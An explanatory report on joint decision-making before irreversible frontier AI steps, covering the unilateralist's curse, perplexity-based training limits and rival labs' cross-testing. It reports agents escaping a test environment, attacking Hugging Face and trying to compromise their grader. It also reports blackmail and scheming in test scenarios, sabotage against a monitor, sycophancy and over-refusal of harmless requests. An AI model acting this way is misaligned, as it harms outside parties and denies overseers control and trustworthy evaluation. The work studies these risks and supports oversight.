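# Shared evaluation and joint decisions before irreversible frontier AI actions

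## Why several careful developers can still take a reckless step

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Some steps they can take are irreversible, meaning that no one can practically undo the main effects. The usual example is posting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Under shared evaluation and joint decisions, developers examine such a step together, or leave the choice to a group or a body acting for it, before one of them goes ahead. These arrangements range from rival companies testing each other's models to public licensing like that for new airliners.

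The case for shared evaluation and joint decisions holds even if no developer is greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it more often than is good, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have imported them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two from England to hunt, thinking that so few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and the restraint of everyone else did not prevent it.

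### The model

Suppose that N developers are each considering the same step. The step has a true value V to the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good and is the same whoever takes the step. No developer knows V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus an error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each developer takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

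Now take a harmful step, so that V is below zero. A developer goes ahead wrongly when its error is large enough to lift its estimate past zero, which means an error greater than −V. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V), and the chance that the developer holds back is F(−V). For nobody to act, all N must hold back, and because the errors are independent the chance of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

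1 − F(−V)^N

With five developers, V = −1, and normal (bell-shaped) errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the harm is as large as a typical error in one developer's judgment. F(1) is 0.841, so each developer goes ahead wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so at least one takes the harmful step 58% of the time. In about 40 of every 58 such cases, the other four developers had correctly judged that the step was not worthwhile.

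The chance that at least one developer takes the step rises with the number of developers, from 29% with two to just under 50% with four and 82% with ten. The notes to the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) prove that this chance approaches 100% as more developers are added, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so bad that even the largest possible error couldn't make it look worthwhile.

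The same problem occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item wins it, and so tends to overpay. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a group's judgment improves as the group grows, but this holds for the average estimate, while the highest estimate gets worse. When any developer can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. In the five-developer example, the average estimate centres on the true value of −1, while the highest of the five averages about +0.16.

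The model so far leaves out self-interest, which in practice adds to the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. One way to model this is to assume that commercial hopes raise every developer's estimate by half a unit. A single developer then errs 31% of the time, and at least one of five errs 84% of the time. Removing the profit motive would bring the five-developer figure back down to 58%, which is still high.

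Independence is the assumption most likely to fail among AI companies. They run similar tests, read the same research and hire from one another, so they will share some of their mistakes. If all five made the same error, they would behave as one developer, and the 58% would fall to 16%. The real figure for a step like this one lies in between, but we cannot determine it from the model.

### Harmful go-aheads and needless holds

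A group can go wrong in two ways. A harmful go-ahead is the error of allowing a step that does more harm than good. A needless hold is the error of blocking a step that would have done more good than harm. To see the second in the model, change V from −1 to +1. Each developer now wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but the world loses the benefit only if all five do, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. Unilateral action all but abolishes needless holds and pays for it in harmful go-aheads. (Give every developer a veto instead and the two figures change places. Bostrom and colleagues count that as the same curse with the sign reversed.)

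Whether unilateral action is worse than leaving the choice to a single decider depends on how many of the steps developers consider are harmful. In a simple comparison, the single decider errs as often as one developer does, good steps are worth +1, and bad ones are worth −1. If one step in ten is harmful, unilateral action loses less than half as much value as the single decider, who lets few bad steps through but blocks 16% of the good ones. Unilateral action becomes worse only when more than about 27% of the steps are harmful. The unilateralist's curse therefore doesn't justify requiring committee approval for every product launch.

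When a step is irreversible, developers have more reason to wait, because they can often still take it later but can't undo it if it proves harmful. Waiting also has drawbacks. Amodei's essay gives the standard argument, that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

### Where the curse matters, and who the developers are

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but held that institutions already deal with much of the problem in practice. For example, if a researcher's software finds a promising malaria molecule and also flags possible side effects, the researcher should still pass the molecule on. Drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects, so an optimistic mistake at the start does little damage. Armstrong thought the curse needs attention where no such later stage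 exists. He named tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies, and wrote that future artificial intelligence falls into all three categories.

Developers can misjudge even a catastrophic step, because the chance of a mistake depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors in their estimates. If the harm and the uncertainty are both ten times larger, the chance is still 58%. Armstrong argued that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates rely on theory and different actors reach very different views.

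In late 2026 the companies usually counted as American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Makers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail them by just over four months, according to a Mozilla estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Under US law, each company still decides whether to release a model. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, surveyed the rules in late November and found that the federal safeguards were voluntary and that bills on mandatory evaluation before deployment had not yet become law. California's statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not make them ask permission. A bill that would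 let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The government can evidently pressure developers even so. In July Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed whether the planned federal review was truly voluntary among the open questions. The White House settled that framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

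Companies sometimes hold back on their own. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes an earlier commitment to admit outside evaluators as voluntary and unilateral. The five-developer model gives a rough estimate of how much one company's restraint can achieve. If one developer rules out the step altogether, the chance of a harmful go-ahead falls from 58% to 50%. The chance doesn't fall at all if that developer already thought the step harmful.

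### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a rule for this situation, the principle of conformity. An actor who wants to serve the common good, and who knows that others could take or spoil the same step alone, should become less likely to act alone. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone in the same position followed the rule, the group could expect neither too many such steps nor too few. The principle doesn't specify how to achieve this. The actors might share what they know before they judge. Each might instead lower its own estimate of the step's value, reasoning that its choice matters only when everyone else has decided against the step. Or they might keep their private opinions and defer to a group or an institution on what to do.

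The paper calls collective deliberation a first line of defence. The developers share data and reasoning in the hope of resolving their disagreement. In the model, talking removes the part of a developer's error that comes from lacking facts another developer has, such as a failed safety test, and leaves the part that comes from differences of judgment. Suppose that talking halves the standard deviation of the errors and leaves the remaining errors independent. Each developer then wrongly goes ahead 2% of the time, and at least one of five does so 11% of the time, down from 58%. The developers don't have to agree to anything or give up the right to decide. If they go further and merge their estimates, the natural joint estimate is the average.

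The paper acknowledges that deliberation has limits. Communication takes time and money. The parties may not know who the others are, though this hardly applies to a handful of famous companies. Disclosure may itself be dangerous, because a developer that explains in detail how its model helps to make a weapon spreads some of that knowledge. Disagreement also often remains after a full briefing. Two companies can accept the same test results and still differ over how much a small chance of disaster should weigh against large and likely benefits. If the talks end without consensus, the most optimistic developer is still free to act. This accounts for the remaining 11% and is the main reason for wanting anything beyond deliberation.

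"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also raises an objection to the principle as a whole. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of the hopeless American position in Vietnam, though most of the colleagues who had access to them presumably thought he should not. A rule of conformity would have kept him quiet. The paper replies that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate, including the public, might have voted for the leak. It adds that in deferential ages the curse may have done good by offsetting excessive caution. This last reply concedes a good deal, since it makes the principle sound only where no strong bias towards caution already exists. The concession seems harmless for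 frontier AI, because commercial pressure, like the curse, pushes developers towards acting.

The working paper raises a second objection, dropped from the 2016 version, that adopting the principle would help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see fall apart. This objection is more awkward for AI companies than the first, because a few very large firms that learn to act together on safety may find it easier to act together on prices as well.

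### What a remedy can change

Some collective remedies improve the information developers use to decide. Developers can pool their risk estimates by a stated formula, let one outside tester examine all their models by the same methods before release, or admit embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. The most optimistic developer can still go ahead, but better information makes errors smaller, so it reduces both harmful decisions to proceed and needless decisions to hold back. No other kind of remedy does both by itself.

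Others change the timing. Under an agreed pause everyone waits, which helps if the developers learn something in the meantime or make the step safer, which raises V. If the step is beneficial, the pause delays it needlessly, for a known length of time. If nothing has changed when the pause ends, the five developers are back at 58%.

The remaining remedies change who decides: a vote among the developers, a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members), or a public authority from which the developer must get a licence. These can prevent harmful actions from going ahead even if nobody learns anything new, because one favourable estimate is no longer enough. They usually also block some actions that should go ahead, and they introduce the errors and motives of whoever now decides. Real schemes combine different kinds of remedy, as when a licensing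 authority requires test results.

A joint decision also restrains only the developers bound by it. Bostrom and colleagues imagined five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. In the running example, even if four developers bound themselves so well that they never erred, there would still be a 16% chance that the fifth goes ahead wrongly. National law has the same limit because it doesn't bind developers in other countries, and the country most optimistic about the step is the most likely to permit it.

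## Which frontier AI actions cannot be undone

Being a little too optimistic about a step does less harm when a developer can reverse it, because the developer can watch what happens and go back if the results are bad. If nobody can reverse the step, the developer has to find its mistake beforehand. Two economics papers from 1974 analyzed how this changes the decision. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. It shows that a decision maker, even one who doesn't mind risk, should reduce the expected benefits of development to account for the options it closes off. Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* shows that people choose irreversible steps too often when they replace uncertain outcomes with their averages. Economists use the term "option value" for the value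 of keeping a choice open while learning more.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a step has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. Acting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a developer that goes by the average payoff will act. Now suppose that waiting one period lowers the payoff by 1 but reveals whether the step would gain or lose. The developer then takes the step only if it would gain, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. Although acting now is worthwhile on average, waiting is worth almost twice as much.

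If the developer can undo a bad step, which caps the loss at 5, acting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, more than the 8.5 from waiting. Waiting is better only if the loss would exceed 20, because 5% of 20 equals the value lost by waiting. If the harm grows by 2 a day, someone has to notice it and reverse the step within ten days to keep the loss from passing 20. A step that the developer could reverse in principle may still exceed that limit because nobody is watching for harm.

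Waiting is better than acting only if the developer learns something from it. Otherwise waiting is worth 3.5, and the developer should have acted. If the check never raises a false alarm, it has to catch only a little more than one in five harmful steps to make waiting the better choice.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else takes the step while the developer waits. If a rival does, the developer has lost 1 by waiting and the world may still lose 100. One company therefore can't preserve the option by itself, which is why irreversible steps in particular need a joint decision.

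### Six candidate steps

Frontier developers take at least six kinds of step that might call for one.

| Step | Who can undo it | How fast | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Nobody, once others have copies | Never | Anyone a user of the copies targets |
| Publishing a training method | Nobody | Never, though harm takes months to arrive | The public, through models that others build |
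| Hosted release | The developer | Minutes to hours for access; past misuse remains | Customers and the people they affect |
| Wide internal use | The developer | Hours to switch off; far longer to check past work | The company first, then outsiders |
| Giving agents internet access | The developer can disconnect them; owners of affected systems must repair the damage | Minutes once someone notices; days or weeks for repairs | Outsiders who never agreed to the risk |
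| A run in which AI improves AI | The developer can stop the run but can't unlearn its results | Hours to stop, if staff still control it | Potentially everyone |

Publishing weights is the clearest irreversible step. The developer can take down its download page but can't delete the copies on other people's machines, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing a training method is just as permanent, but readers still need chips, data and months of work to turn it into a model, so others have time to prepare. Developers think hard about much smaller disclosures. When OpenAI released figures on its own training progress in November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision took some consideration because competitors would see more clearly where the company stood.

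In a hosted release, customers send requests to servers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can cut off access but can't recall answers the model has already given. If a customer has used the model to break into a hospital's computers, closing the service afterwards doesn't undo the break-in. A thief who copied the weights would turn the hosted release into a public one.

Wide internal use of a model can be hard to undo, even though it looks safer because the company is the only customer. A model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments leaves work throughout the company's systems. If the model later proves untrustworthy, staff have to check that work or throw it away, and there is more of it with every month of use. Agents (models that use software to carry out tasks by themselves) with internet access can also damage systems that the developer has no authority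 to repair.

A run in which AI improves AI is hard to place on this scale. Staff can stop the computers, but they'll still know whatever the run discovered, and so will anyone who steals it. It is also unclear when such a run begins. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki disclosed that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He also thought that a rapid succession of fundamental advances in training could come as soon as 2027. Developers who agree to decide jointly before such a run may never be able to identify which run requires the decision.

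### A suspended release and an unreleased model

The moment of release is a poor guide to what developers can undo. In 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a hosted model, and a suspension soon afterwards kept it off the market for about 18 days. A suspension limits the loss from a bad release. If this one was unnecessary, customers suffered a real but limited loss, about 18 days' use of the model.

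The other event was the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and for the test it had made them less likely to refuse such work. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Roughly 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

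OpenAI never meant to release the research model, and it deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack. The company also had not decided to give the agents open internet access; they found a way out of a test environment it had built to be isolated. A joint decision procedure that began only at release, or when a developer chose to connect its agents to the internet, would not have been triggered.

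Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the work of undoing the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials that the agents had reached. When it published that account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI publicly identified its own models on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI could have stepped in earlier but missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The agents also got into other outside systems.

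The lasting damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents gained access to some internal datasets, and that access cannot be undone, but their aim was narrow. Equally skilled agents with a destructive aim could have done much more irreparable damage.

The attack also provides an argument for publishing weights. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. For this use at least, withholding those weights would have been needless.

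### When to call the group together

Developers can keep making most decisions alone, so a group needs an agreed trigger for when a step is dangerous enough to require a joint decision. After the Hugging Face attack, it seems clear that the trigger should come before anyone tests a model's dangerous skills. Holland & Knight's summary of Amodei's essay on pacing includes several candidates: the computing power used in training, the nature of the training runs, the use of AI to improve AI, and checkpoints based on a model's capabilities.

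Compute, the amount of computation used in a training run, is the easiest trigger to apply, because developers know roughly how much a run will need before it starts and can all count it in the same units. But training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a run within a fixed limit can produce a model that would once have needed eight times as much. A staff member of METR, which tests frontier models, raised this problem in a personal comment included in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, and a measure of compute alone leaves them out.

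Capability thresholds are closer to the harm. In Holland & Knight's illustration, a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate must pass agreed safety checks before its developer goes further. But nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold until someone has built and tested it, and OpenAI was running such a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them, so the score may be unreliable. Developers also can't test for skills they haven't thought of.

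### The perplexity limit

OpenAI's proposal is an attempt to find an earlier signal. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it hasn't seen. The developer notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the logarithms, averages them and reverses the sign:

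log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first one. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.69 means the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company says transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached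 a concrete milestone.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Their first threshold depends on monitorability (whether people can still follow what a model is doing). They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but did not give a number.

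Perplexity is attractive as a trigger mainly because a developer can measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Staff could stop there and call the group together before anyone turned the model into an agent or tested its hacking ability.

It is much less clear that several companies could use the same limit. Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare across labs, because developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* includes this weakness and three others that he listed. OpenAI's published scores come from a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and other labs' figures aren't available. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's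 AI chief also said labs' scores aren't directly comparable.

Part of the difficulty is that a model's loss per token depends on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. That gap is as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and the OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, which seems right, since developers could divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Developers would also need a common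 test text that none of them had trained on, and someone they all trusted to run the test.

Even if perplexity scores could be compared perfectly, they would still miss whatever developers add after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. As thezvi noted, OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

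In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. On these figures, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the original speed. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed frontier models, particularly if a limit pushes companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

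Developers could also game the measure. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, though it may be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be easy. An outside tester with an unpublished text would make such sabotage harder.

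Even with honest scores, a group wouldn't know where to set the limit. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance that particular skills would appear at particular scores. If the group sets the limit too late, developers will reach dangerous capabilities before it meets, and if it sets the limit too early, it will delay useful models. Perplexity therefore seems better suited to deciding when the group should meet than what it should permit. To decide what to permit, the group would still have to consider results from capability tests run in a properly secured environment.

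The group would also need to know when it could move past the limit. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe and that developers are unlikely to find a way soon. He would prefer compute caps or delays before deployment. If he is right about the evidence, stopping at the limit is like the version of the opening example in which waiting reveals nothing and is worth 3.5 instead of 8.5. Pachocki suggests, as the milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would still have to agree beforehand on what that successor must detect and how reliably.

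## Pooling risk estimates: rival labs test each other's models

When developers meet to discuss a step, they will usually disagree about how dangerous it is. One remedy is to pool their estimates into a single figure. Frontier developers don't appear to have done this yet, at least not in public, but they have exchanged some of the evidence such estimates depend on. In the best-documented exchange, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models.

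### The 2025 cross-tests

Each company tested the other's models with alignment tests it already used in-house. These tests check whether a model is inclined to misbehave, for example by deceiving its user or helping a criminal, in situations that might tempt it. The companies reached each other's models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use, and both relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market. The companies showed each other their results before publishing them on the same day in August.

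*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. The main tool was a version of Claude that played a user, invented unusual situations and talked to the model under test. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations and was nearly always blind to which model it was judging.

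GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their operating instructions encouraged it. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme test conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a set of scenarios Anthropic built by hand, where a model could resort to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

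OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models in four areas. The models were good at following their operating instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. Without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more.

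The fourth area was scheming. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research built 13 scenarios, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times per model. In one, an agent has to promise its supervisor that it won't use a powerful tool, and then gets a task where breaking the promise would be to its advantage. Across all 13, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. Both o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse.

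In Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, o4-mini looked safer than o3, but in OpenAI's scheming scenarios it looked less safe. Both results may be right, since blackmail is only one way to misbehave. Someone who had seen only one company's tests could easily have been too confident about which model was safer.

### Why the scores can't simply be merged

Both companies warned against close comparison of their numbers, for reasons that would also trouble anyone trying to pool risk estimates.

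Tests of a rival's models can be skewed because each company knows its own models best. In most of its tests, Anthropic wrote the models' use of tools as ordinary text, in a format it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the format in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also ran a sabotage test, in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. The Claude models succeeded far more often, which would suggest they pose the bigger risk, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to capability differences under its own setup, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

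The choice of tests can instead make a rival's models look better. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so a rival's model with different weaknesses will tend to look good on them. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults and had to modify them before they would work with o3 and o4-mini. An unfamiliar format makes a rival's models look worse, and nobody measured how far these two effects cancel.

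Automatic grading also distorted results. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways and had software grade the answers. Claude scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the graded answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, because the software had often counted a polite redirection as a failure. If the companies had exchanged only scores, they might have argued over a gap caused mostly by these errors.

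Neither company estimated how likely a model was to cause real harm. Both said they were studying what models might try to do, not how often models would have the opportunity. A group deciding whether to allow a release needs an estimate of the probability of harm, and deriving one from "9% of samples in an artificial scenario" takes a lot of further judgment.

The tests also came too late to affect the decision to release. Bowman and colleagues even took some comfort in the models having been in use for a while without major surprises, but developers don't have that kind of evidence before an irreversible step. The findings also may not have surprised the companies very much, and outside tests reduce a developer's errors only to the extent that they turn up something new. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, though it valued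 some scenarios outside its usual range, including tests of whether a model would leak its employer's wrongdoing.

### What the companies have shared since

Anthropic was glad to have taken part but expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small share of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and a lot of expertise in unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standardisation.

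The companies could already talk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In April 2026 three of them were using it to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's output, which can produce an imitation at a fraction of the cost. US officials reportedly thought unauthorised copying was costing American labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

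This shows that rivals can share sensitive information quickly, but the circumstances were favourable because each company gains when the others help it detect copying. A company that tells its rivals its model is dangerous gains much less, and may give them an argument against its product.

Talks on safety itself have been less public. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details.

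The most specific public promise came on 9 November, when governments and companies meeting in Paris signed a declaration known as the Paris call (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold risk assessments, stress-test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They also saw value in sharing timely information about serious incidents and early warning signs, including directly between AI companies.

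A common format would help with some of the problems of 2025. If every developer had to describe its test setup in the same way, readers could see where a rival's model had been at a disadvantage. But sharing only "non-sensitive" information leaves out much of what matters most about a dangerous model, such as exactly how far it can help someone build a weapon. The text doesn't require signatories to state a probability of harm, or to publish before they release a model. A repository like this could give outsiders better evidence for their own estimates, but the developer would still make the decision.

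The list of signatories is a bigger weakness. Nine governments and nine companies signed, but only two of the five American frontier developers did, OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit noted that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The US Treasury secretary had attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The declaration also isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up on it.

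### Turning five estimates into one

Suppose developers went further and reported probabilities. Five labs estimate the chance that releasing a certain model would lead to a disaster within a year, and they report 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 20%. These estimates are worth combining only if all five labs answered the same question, with the same definition of disaster and the same period.

The ordinary average is 7.6%. The median, or middle report, is 5%. A third method averages the reports in log-odds. The odds of a disaster are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

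L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The five log-odds are about −3.89, −3.48, −2.94, −2.44 and −1.39. Their average is −2.83, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 17, or a probability of 5.6%.

The methods differ most in how they treat extreme reports.

| Reports | Average | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 8 and 20% | 7.6% | 5% | 5.6% |
| The highest lab reports 40% instead of 20% | 11.6% | 5% | 6.7% |
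| The lowest lab reports 0.01% instead of 2% | 7.2% | 5% | 2.0% |

The ordinary average is right when the labs have rival theories, one of which is correct, and the group considers each equally likely. The chance of disaster is then one fifth of 2% plus one fifth of 3% and so on, which is the average. These conditions probably come closest to describing labs that have shared all their evidence and still disagree. Averaging also avoids dismissing a lone high estimate, since more than half of the 7.6% comes from the lab that reported 20%.

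The median is the right choice when the group suspects that some report is badly wrong, either by mistake or because a lab skewed its figure. One lab can't move the median very far. If the lab at 5% switched its report to 100%, the median would rise only to 8%. The drawback is that the group ignores a lab that is alone in being right. This is quite possible in safety testing, where a single lab may have run the one test that found the problem.

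Averaging in log-odds suits labs that read similar evidence and make proportional errors, meaning that a lab is as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. Its serious drawback for safety decisions is that a single lab very confident that the risk is low can pull the pooled estimate down to 2%, as the last row of the table shows. A lab that reported exactly zero would make the pooled estimate zero whatever the others reported. In either case, the most optimistic developer would again be deciding for the group.

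The choice of pooling formula can determine whether the labs release the model. If the release gains 7 when it goes well and loses 100 in a disaster, it is worthwhile on average only when the chance of disaster is below 7/107, or about 6.5%. The group would go ahead if it used the median or the log-odds average, and hold back if it used the ordinary average. The labs therefore need to agree on the formula before anyone has seen the reports, because otherwise each will argue for the one that gives its preferred answer.

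### Pushing the figure away from 50%

Forecasting researchers often move a pooled estimate further from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is suitably cautious, while the group has more evidence and can be more confident. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, averaged forecasts in log-odds and multiplied the result by a constant. Their method beat several common ways of combining forecasts in a test on 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters.

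With a constant of 1.5, the five labs' estimate falls from 5.6% to 1.4%. When everyone already puts the risk below 50%, this adjustment always makes the step look safer, which should worry a group deciding on something irreversible.

It's also doubtful that 50% is the right place to push from. Suppose that all five labs started with the same estimate and that each then saw separate evidence. If L₀ is the log-odds of the starting estimate, the correct combined figure is

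L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀) + … + (L₅ − L₀)

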